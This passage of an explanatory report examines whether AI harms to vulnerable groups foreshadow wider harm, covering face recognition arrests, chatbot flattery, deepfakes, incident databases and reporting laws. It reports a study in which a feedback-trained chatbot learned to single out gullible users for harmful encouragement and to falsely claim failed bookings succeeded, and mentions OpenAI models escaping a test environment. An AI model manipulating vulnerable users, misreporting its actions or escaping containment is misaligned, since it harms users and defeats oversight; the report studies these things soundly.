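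Fourteen cases are too few to establish a trend, and they probably leave out many people who took a plea deal or never learned why the police had picked them. The count is also uncertain. The federation knew of at least nine cases in March 2026, while the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives 15 in June. Other cases have surfaced that aren't among the 14, such as that of Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft (Action News Jax, *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*).

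Dillon's case comes close to the first step of the test, because it put a white man in the same position as Black suspects who had been harmed earlier. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. They ran grainy security pictures through a system using algorithms from the French company Idemia, and it returned Dillon's picture with a similarity score of 93%. A restaurant employee then picked him out of a set of photos. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town.

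Idemia is one of the companies whose gaps between groups had narrowed on all three measures the federation checked, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertises a top-tier place for fairness in false matches. That kind of fairness could not have helped Dillon, because the software searches a large collection of photographs for similar faces and may return a man who resembles a blurred suspect, whatever his race. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so the 93% score did not mean a 93% chance that the police had the right man.

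The photo line-up then seemed to confirm the computer's mistake. When police place a lookalike chosen by a computer among people who look less like the suspect, a witness tends to choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In four cases, including those of Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, police seem not to have checked whether the person had been in the state or city where the crime took place.

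Facial recognition produces more false matches for some groups, which better training data could reduce, but bad pictures, huge photo collections and careless detectives endanger everyone the police might search for. Black people were harmed first and most often partly because police arrest them more often and hold more of their photographs, which made them more exposed to both problems.

Greater accuracy has not ended the harm. It makes each search safer but also encourages police to run more searches, and, as NIST has pointed out, departments may keep using old software. The harm is still concentrated among Black people, though apparently less than it was. It also still falls on people with little money. After marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee, she lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills from jail. None of the 14 is known to be rich or well connected.

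Courts and local rules have provided some protection. Detroit, where police wrongly arrested three of the people on the list, no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a bad cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Such a rule protects both Black and white suspects, and if other courts adopted it, it would also apply to the face matches that immigration agents make in the street.

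### Chatbots that learn whom to flatter

Chatbot companies can improve their products by training them on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training might do to easily influenced people. The study used a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other AI models play the users and give the ratings.

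In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist. Some simulated users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and rated the chatbot highly if they got it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them. The team then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, with background details that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful ideas, while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

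Standard public tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the behaviour: the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training. Mixing in safety training did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

This pattern weakens the case for treating harm to vulnerable people as an early warning of wider harm. The harm had no tendency to spread to other users, because the model got its best ratings by treating the two groups differently. Most users would have seen a decent chatbot and might have assumed that anyone who had a bad experience had brought it on themselves.

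But the model's advice changed when the researchers gave it two nearly identical users who differed only in their character traits. Anyone who begins to sound dependent on the chatbot, perhaps after a bereavement or a run of sleepless nights, could therefore move from the 98% of users into the 2%.

In another setting in the same study, a fault affected sceptical and gullible users alike. The chatbot was supposed to book tickets, but its booking tool kept failing. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When the team filtered out the bad examples during training, the model stopped making this false claim and instead learned to talk people out of travelling.

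These experiments involved no real people, but a related problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update had gone to users in general, whatever their mental health.

The best-known deaths linked to chatbots are of teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT at length. Both families sued. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025 and agreed to settle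 the Setzer case in January 2026.

Teenagers were not the first chatbot users to be harmed. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks confiding his fears about climate change to a chatbot on the Chai app. His case is more evidence against the theory that harms reach children before they reach adults. But he was very anxious, so he may still have belonged to a vulnerable group.

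In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not whether it made anyone ill, since many of them would have been in crisis anyway and some may have got useful advice.

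Evidence about adults with no earlier mental illness is thinner. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who said he had no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that a chatbot was helping her reach her dead brother. But she had a history of depression and anxiety, took stimulants and had barely slept, so she is a poor example of someone at no special risk.

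A 2026 study in *Science* gives better evidence of how the fault affects ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers more highly, and training a model on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

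*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational user could drift into a false belief if a chatbot kept choosing its replies to agree with them. The result proves this is possible but can't show how often it happens to real people.

This suggests that chatbots flatter vulnerable people and other users alike, but that the harm varies greatly in severity. A typical adult might leave an argument with a friend unresolved when an apology would have settled it, while a teenager in despair might die. The deaths were a good reason to check for flattery in everyone's chatbot, but a poor guide to how badly it would hurt most people.

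### Sexual deepfakes, fraud and politics

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. By 2019 the company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent. On the main websites for such videos, every subject was a woman.

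Actresses were highly exposed, despite their money and fame, because early deepfake software needed many pictures of a face. They also had little recourse. Scarlett Johansson, who could afford any lawyer, said in 2018 that fighting such videos was mostly "a lost cause". Ordinary women had even less chance of getting them taken down.

The face-swapping software worked on anyone, which gives a clear result for the first step of the test. It could have put a politician's face on a thief just as easily, and women were the first victims because of what its first users wanted. Predicting who would be harmed next was harder, because that depended on who else would find a use for the software.

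Early sexual deepfakes were a very good warning of later sexual deepfakes. The early ones targeted actresses, but as the software came to need fewer pictures, people also used it to target classmates and colleagues. In 2020 researchers found that users of a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

Over 11 days from 29 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based these estimates on a sample of 20,000 images. Users only had to reply to a woman's photograph on the social network X and ask Grok to undress her. AI Forensics, a research group, found that about four in five of the people Grok showed in minimal clothing were women. Eight years after the first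 deepfakes, the harm was far more common but still mostly affected women.

The use of fakes in fraud and politics grew later. In 2019 criminals imitated an executive's voice to trick a British energy company out of about $240,000. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. In January of that year, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary.

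Two of these three cases relied on cloned voices, which came from separate research on artificial speech. Those frauds would probably have happened without pornographic deepfakes. The link is stronger for blackmail, which used the same kind of tool and exploited the same kind of shame as pornographic deepfakes. The FBI warned in 2023 that criminals were turning people's social media pictures into fake nudes and demanding money, and that they had targeted children as well as adults.

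The first harm, sexual deepfakes of women, was mostly an early use of a general capability. It was a useful sign that anyone with a computer could now fake a person convincingly, but so was a harmless demonstration such as the fake Barack Obama video that BuzzFeed released in April 2018. Many people worried about political deepfakes too early. Commentators expected them to disrupt the American elections of 2018 and 2020, but neither was disrupted much. California passed laws against both political and sexual deepfakes in 2019, but Congress did not make it a federal crime to publish sexual ones until 2025, more than seven years after women began complaining about harm that was already happening.

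A public outcry and simultaneous pressure from several governments led X to limit the Grok feature in stages during January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

### Young workers as canaries

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied AI and jobs using monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared age groups in each from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025.

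Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. For software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The 13% figure comes from comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, because a company in trouble might cut junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, and was absent where they used it to help with their own work.

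Critics have mainly questioned the timing. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so they had reason to stop recruiting graduates before AI could do much of the work. Comparing workers within a firm accounts for shocks that affect everyone there equally, but not fully for one that affects junior programmers most. The economists replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Economic Innovation Group looked at national surveys in 2025 and found no clear sign that AI was disrupting employment as a whole. These surveys include far fewer young workers in any one occupation than the economists' data, so they could easily miss a decline of this size.

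Whether young workers' losses are a warning to older workers depends on why employers are hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. If so, a 45-year-old will face the same risk only as AI acquires the skills that come with practice.

A simpler explanation is that companies find it easier not to hire than to dismiss staff. New graduates would then suffer first because they are looking for work, and an older developer who lost his job would be in the same position. Comparing older and younger applicants would test this.

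Data from early 2026 only partly support the simpler explanation, a freeze on hiring. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in January that young people were mostly failing to get into exposed occupations, not losing jobs in them at an unusual rate. In March, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimated that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, but found no such fall for workers over 25. If a hiring freeze fully explained the pattern, older applicants should have struggled too. However, the estimate for young workers was only just statistically significant, so a similar test with a few more months of data could give a different result.

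Massenkoff and McCrory also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. So more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the difficulties of young workers had not visibly spread to older ones. To see whether that is changing, an older developer would learn more from how long laid-off colleagues take to find work than from another report on graduate hiring.

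## What AI incident records can and cannot show

The payroll records used in the research on young workers cover almost everyone at the firms studied, so economists could compare age groups fairly. Nobody keeps such complete records of harm from AI. Anyone checking whether a harm has reached a new group has to start with public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and software compile mostly from the news.

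### Two databases made from news stories

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report of harm, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that reach the news, and almost all the reports are in English. A single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident therefore depends partly on how much time the submitter had.

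The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to compile its entries from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. Another model then uses three articles about each event to record the type of harm, its severity, the country and the kind of people affected. The software processes about 1,000 events about AI each day, and the OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the number that become entries.

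The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to create a separate entry, so a wrongful arrest, the lawsuit a year later and the settlement after that could appear as three incidents.

Both databases have a field for the people harmed. Editors of the AI Incident Database name or describe them, while the OECD's software assigns them to broad categories such as workers, a category that covers both warehouse temps and bank executives. Neither database has a standard field for the date the system was first used or the people it first affected. A reader can learn from the news report on Nijeer Parks that he spent ten days in jail, but not when the police began running face searches or whose faces they searched for before his. To find out who a tool was first used on, a researcher has to look for contracts and council minutes.

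### What gets into the news

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents by country in AIAAIC, another public database. The United States had 46.9%, Britain 6.5% and China 5.9%. China has about four times as many people as the United States and uses face recognition widely, so the gap probably reflects where the reporters are more than where the harm is. In the AI Incident Database, the companies most often listed as the system's user were Tesla, with 39 incidents, and Facebook, with 36. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on the media over-represents large, English-speaking companies. A county welfare office using software from a little-known vendor is much less likely to make the news than Tesla.

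Slow harms are even harder to find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from these three databases. Every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so none was a child's own account. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a specific incident that anyone could report.

Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when the public is paying attention to AI, but that journalists may lose interest in incidents as they become routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, reports of a harm could fall as the harm became common.

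Aviation is often the model for AI incident reporting, but its records also have gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that investigators had published a final report on only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. Airlines do know how many flights they operate, whereas for most AI systems the public does not know how many people use them or are subject to their decisions.

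The number of incident records can differ greatly from the number of cases or harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined whether American chatbot users who talked about suicide or self-harm were getting worse responses in 2025 than in 2024. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the new entries each covered large numbers of users.

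The team then made its own estimate, mainly from ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, each company's share of web traffic and percentages that OpenAI had published. By that estimate, Americans had about 4 million such conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number that went badly rose while the share fell from about 60% to 33%.

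The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations and the team applied those rates to every conversation about suicide on every company's chatbot. The improvement is easier to believe, since OpenAI's newer models did better on the same kind of test. But the estimate applies the same rates to a 14-year-old on a role-playing app and an adult using ChatGPT. If responses to teenagers got worse while responses to adults improved, the average rate of bad responses could still have fallen.

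The method Mengesha and colleagues propose would help with this. It requires an analyst to state who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. Someone studying whether harm spreads could ask how many of the benefit claimants a fraud system checks wrongly lose money each year, then ask the same about pensioners. Answering either question requires the number of people checked in that group, which an agency should know but may not publish.

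### How a database can get the order wrong

News coverage can make a vulnerable group seem to have suffered first when it didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty system starts harming 20 people a year in a vulnerable group and 20 a year in another group on the same day. Journalists are already investigating how the system treats the vulnerable group, so they hear about one in ten cases there, but only one in a hundred in the other group. On average, the first story about the vulnerable group will appear after six months, and the first about the other group after five years. A lead time calculated from a database of these stories would be about four and a half years, although the true lead time is zero.

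Something like this may have happened with face recognition. *Gender Shades* gave reporters good reason to look for Black victims. Kimberlee Williams, who is white, was among the first to be arrested, but her case was the last to become public.

Incident records probably also undercount harms to vulnerable people, because many of these people never appear in the news. A defendant who takes a plea deal may not find out that software picked him out. Someone facing deportation may not want to talk to a reporter. Even when the press covers a large failure, it can be recorded as a single entry. Indiana's automated welfare system turned down a million applications, but an incident count could give it the same weight as one bad chatbot conversation.

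These errors don't cancel out predictably, so the order of database entries is weak evidence of who was harmed first, even though an entry is good evidence that a harm happened.

### What companies have to report

Governments could fill some of these gaps by making companies report incidents. The broadest duty is in the European Union, where *Article 73* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report any "serious incident" to a regulator in the country where it happened. High-risk systems include many of those used in policing, migration, education, hiring and public services.

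An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and two days for infrastructure disruptions and for infringements that affect people across several countries.

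The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* says the duty to report incidents is meant to create an early warning system. But under the Commission's draft guidance, which the law firm Freshfields summarised in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), companies can ignore one-off violations of rights and need only report those that are serious and affect many people. This rule is poorly suited to early warning, because the first known case of a harm often looks like a one-off.

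If Robert Dillon had been arrested in France, the arrest would probably not have counted unless it seriously damaged his health. A face recognition system that frequently misidentified people of one ethnic background would count, but somebody would first have to notice the pattern in the individual mistakes.

The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs might well qualify, because one of the draft's examples is a system that wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, so that doctors miss an illness. Even then, the deadline would start only when the company became aware of the harm, and outside researchers found the problem with the hospital software.

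It isn't clear whether Article 73 applies yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* says it took effect on 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: 2 December 2027 for most uses, such as policing and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The dates differ because an amendment passed in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Article 73's own date alone but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which company could be in breach, so the bank's dates are probably the ones that matter in practice.

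The same amendment matters even more for vulnerable groups. A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare office that installs a scoring tool this winter could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act's high-risk rules apply.

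General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside Article 73, but Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This requirement might cover a suicide like Adam Raine's. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

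American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They also include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. New York's RAISE Act covers similar events from 2027 and requires developers to report them to the state within 72 hours. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the reports to be public.

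California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, deals with a harm that has already happened, but it does not require companies to report individual cases. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This figure will be hard to interpret. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If the law had applied and each of those appeals had counted as a referral, his case could have added them all to the total, while a chatbot that never mentioned a helpline would have added nothing.

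The table shows how some of the harms described earlier would probably fare if they happened where each law applied.

| Harm | EU Article 73 | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software underrates sick Black patients | Probably, once the company knows | No | No |
| Police jail one man after a false face match | Probably not | No | No |
| Face recognition often misidentifies one ethnic group | Yes | No | No |
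| A teenager dies after months of chatbot conversations | Probably not, though Article 55 may apply | No | Only as a count of referrals |
| A chatbot makes sexual images of real women | Probably not | No | No |

The EU chose a ban instead for the last of these. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems intended to make such images without consent, and systems that foreseeably make them because they lack adequate safeguards.

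### A signal from drug safety

Drug regulators also work with incomplete reports and often don't know how many people took a medicine. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, which pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. People can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Even so, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

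Drug regulators get around this by looking at the mix of reports instead of the total. If an unusually large share of the reports on one drug are about liver damage, they investigate. The same method would work for AI. In this invented example, a regulator has received 200 reports about one system and 5,000 about all others.

| | Wrongly stopped benefits | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system | 30 | 170 | 200 |
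| All other systems | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The odds that a report on this system concerns stopped benefits are 30 to 170, or about 0.176. For all other systems they are 100 to 4,900, or about 0.020. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *reporting odds ratio*:

(30 ÷ 170) ÷ (100 ÷ 4,900) ≈ 8.6

The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6 to 13.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio easily meets a common drug-safety test for a signal, which requires at least three reports and an interval whose lower end is above 1.

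This doesn't mean claimants are 8.6 times as likely to lose their benefits under this system, because the 200 reports might come from 2,000 claimants or two million. The other systems in the table also probably include chatbots and self-driving cars, which can't stop anyone's benefits, so a fairer comparison would use only other benefit systems.

Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a newspaper covers the story and another 30 people report stopped benefits, the ratio doubles to about 17, though the system is no worse than before. A bigger scandal elsewhere can hide the problem. If the regulator also receives 900 reports about another state's system, all concerning stopped benefits, the first system's ratio falls to about 0.9, which no longer signals a problem.

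Even a reliable signal would not predict whether harm will spread. The calculation behind the ratio of 8.6 includes nothing about future users, so the result would be the same whether the agency was about to scrap the system or ten other agencies were about to buy it. To estimate how often such signals are followed by wider harm (their positive predictive value), researchers would have to follow many flagged systems for years, including those that never reached other users.

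The ratio could still help a regulator notice the spread of harm soon after it began. If every report included the person's group, the regulator could calculate the ratio separately for benefit claimants and pensioners each year and see when the ratio for pensioners began to rise.

### Following a system to its next users

A better forecast would start with decisions to buy or extend AI tools. A tool usually reaches new people only after somebody buys it, connects it to another database or changes the rules for its use, and these decisions often leave records. If a vendor whose software wrongly stops benefits in one state wins a contract to check pensions in another, that contract is a more direct warning to pensioners than reports from benefit claimants.

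Since December 2022, the Dutch government has published a register of public-sector algorithms. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Nevada, Reno, run the Atlas of Surveillance, which lists the technology that police forces use, town by town. Students and volunteers built much of it from news stories and public documents. Comparing copies of a register like this saved at different times could show which kinds of police force adopt a tool after the first forces do.

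But registers depend on agencies being honest and on someone putting in the time. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory described Mobile Fortify's unfinished safeguards only after agents had begun scanning people. A register of purchases would also miss SAVE's expansion, because the government already owned the system and changed who could use it and how.

Companies know a lot about where their systems are used. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt recommend that developers share figures on use by region, sector and purpose, as well as information about the products other firms build on their models. They say this is difficult because companies have little incentive to publish such figures, no agreed standards exist for them, and the developer of an openly released model may not know who is using it.

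### Legal-aid offices and clinics

A register can't show whether the harm spread with the tool. To find that out, someone has to be in contact with the people affected. In public health, sentinel sites are clinics that agree to report every case of a disease such as flu, so that officials can follow its spread without counting every patient. Legal-aid offices could do something similar for AI harms, and some have done so without planning to.

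In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Legal Aid of Arkansas soon heard from clients whose hours had been cut sharply. One client, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The lawyers sued, and the lawsuit revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for hundreds of people. A client on her own might have blamed a harsh assessor, but Legal Aid could see that many people's hours had fallen at the same time.

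In Britain, the Child Poverty Action Group runs an Early Warning System, to which welfare advisers send cases showing how benefit changes affect families. The group has used these cases to criticise the digital design of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The scheme covers all kinds of problems with benefits, so it can pick up harm from a system that nobody has recognised as AI.

Clinics could do the same for chatbots. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people in hospital that year after they lost touch with reality because of AI. That count has no denominator. If a hospital asked every new psychiatric patient about chatbot use, it could work out how common such cases were and whether they were increasing among people with no earlier illness.

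A legal-aid office can't detect by itself whether a harm has spread to the general population, because nearly all its clients are poor. A network meant to detect spread would also need sites with different clients, such as a family doctor in a prosperous suburb or a law firm that handles pension disputes. If the same fault turned up at those sites a year later, researchers would know when it appeared and which group it affected, and they might be able to link it to the earlier cases. It would also be useful to know if the fault never appeared there.

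The main problem is staff time. Legal-aid lawyers already turn people away, and filling in forms leaves them less time for clients. Confidentiality is another problem, because a client who came for help with an eviction hasn't agreed to be part of a study.

### Reports from the people affected

The people affected could also report harm themselves. Gentelet (2024), in *Needed*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI laws in Europe, Canada and the United States focus on the threats regulators expect and give citizens no early-warning channel for what actually happens to them. That is no longer quite true in Europe, where the AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach. California's SB 53 also provides for the public to report incidents, although few people will witness one that meets the law's definition.

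Some groups collect their own reports, such as the Human Line Project, a support group that gathers accounts of harm from chatbots. Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter who believed ChatGPT had helped him discover a new mathematics, went on to work with the group. Accounts sent to the group can describe the gradual build-up of harm that news reports miss. But the people who send them in have found the group, can write about what happened and now believe the chatbot was at fault, so they may differ a lot from other users.

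Reporting can be dangerous for the people who have the most harm to report. Gentelet found that some people at her talks worried, with reason, about legal action if they protested. A migrant who reported a mistaken face scan would have to describe where and when it happened, which could help the government find him if it obtained the report. Homeland Security has already used administrative subpoenas to try to identify people who ran social media accounts about immigration agents' movements, though it withdrew some of the subpoenas after the account owners went to court. A database of people harmed by AI could also be put to new uses, as other databases in this history were.

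*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews with pilots in Greece who held back incident reports because they feared blame and damage to their careers. The United States partly addresses this fear by letting pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes their names before it shares anything, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A charity or university could run a similar scheme for AI, but only the government could promise not to use a report against the person who sent it.

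Removing names also makes reports harder to check, because nobody can call back to confirm a date or ask whether two reports describe the same event. Even without a name, "Deaf asylum seeker, fitted with a GPS tag in March" could identify one man in a small town. Statisticians often deal with this risk by withholding any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people. But the earliest cases of a new harm nearly always number fewer than ten, so the people who run the scheme would have to see the small numbers even if they never published them.

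## How to rank incidents, and the objection to treating victims as warnings

A regulator or charity that collects reports of AI harm will usually get more than its staff can investigate. If harm to one group can warn of harm to others, the staff should take that into account when they decide where to start. A simple rule adds the two considerations together:

priority = present harm + (probability of spread × further harm if it spreads)

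Present harm here means the harm the first group will keep suffering if nobody acts, since no investigation can prevent harm that has already happened. The probability must cover a fixed period, so suppose the staff look five years ahead.

This example compares two invented incidents. In incident A, benefits software is wrongly stopping people's payments. In incident B, police are using an unreliable face-matching app on migrants. One unit of harm is a week's lost income, or something about as bad.

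| Incident | Present harm | Chance of spread | Further harm if it spreads | Expected further harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 260,000 |

Judged only by present harm, A would come first, because its present harm is five times B's. Under the rule, B comes first, but only while B's chance of spread exceeds 28% (10,000 + 0.28 × 500,000 = 150,000). The ranking is even more sensitive to errors in A's chance of spread. If that chance were 21% instead of 10%, the two incidents would tie.

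### Guessing the chance of spread

Nobody can reliably tell a 20% chance of spread from a 35% chance, because nobody has followed a complete set of tools to see how many spread. Surviving records could be badly misleading, as in the earlier invented example, where they made a true figure of 20% look like 71%.

Suppose the staff have no evidence about whether A or B is more likely to spread, so they give both the same chance. A then comes first whatever that chance is, because its present harm and its possible further harm are both larger. So the general claim that tools used on vulnerable people tend to spread is no reason to start with B. The staff would need evidence about B in particular, such as a contract to supply the app to highway patrols.

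That kind of evidence often takes little effort to get. If the staff think B's chance is somewhere between 20% and 60%, they can't rank the two incidents, but a day spent reading police contracts might show which should rank higher. They should also be ready to revise their estimates, since a policy change can make a sensible estimate wrong, as it did with SAVE in 2025.

Writing the estimates down and checking them later would help show how accurate they are. About half of the incidents that the staff gave a 50% chance of spreading should have spread within five years. Checking would also give researchers a list they lack, one of harmful tools that includes those whose harms did not spread.

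### What can be undone, and at what cost

An agency can repay a wrongly stopped benefit, though perhaps too late to save someone's home, but it can't undo a death. If B's spread would be easy to reverse, the staff could deal with A first and return to B once they knew more. Waiting is riskier if police forces will have bought equipment and retrained officers by then.

The rule also leaves out what action would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose £1 million would prevent 80% of the harm from A (120,000 units) and £4 million would prevent 90% of the harm from B (234,000 units). Spending on A would then prevent about twice as much harm per pound, so A should come first after all.

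Some actions help only one of the groups. A regulator could block the contract with the highway patrols, which would remove 250,000 of B's 260,000 units but do nothing for the migrants. Governments did much the same with Australia's welfare cards and Britain's identity cards.

### The canary's point of view

That is the practical side of a moral objection to treating victims as warnings. The argument goes as follows:

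1. If harm to one group matters partly because it warns other people, then harm that will not spread gets less priority than equal harm that will.
2. Harm often stays with a group because its members can't refuse it and other people can.
3. So the people who get less priority will often be those with the least power.
4. People who suffer equally have an equal claim to help, whatever their suffering reveals about anyone else's future.
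5. Ranking incidents by their value as warnings therefore treats some of the least powerful people unfairly.

The first premise is arithmetic. If two incidents each involve 20,000 units of present harm, and one also has a 30% chance of causing 200,000 more, that one's priority is 80,000 and the other's is 20,000. The second premise is true of several tools in this history, such as ankle monitors, which spread from people on probation to asylum seekers but never to most voters. The disagreement is mainly about the fourth premise, and about what an equal claim to help requires when there isn't enough help for everyone.

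Felix Cohen compared Indians to a miner's canary, and some of them disliked the comparison. Indian Country Today said in an editorial that the image seemed to make Indians objects of amusement "whose most useful purpose was to die". It preferred Cohen's own words, which it found more ominous, but the complaint applies to much of the later writing that borrowed his image. A miner carries a canary underground to test the air, and accepts that the bird may die.

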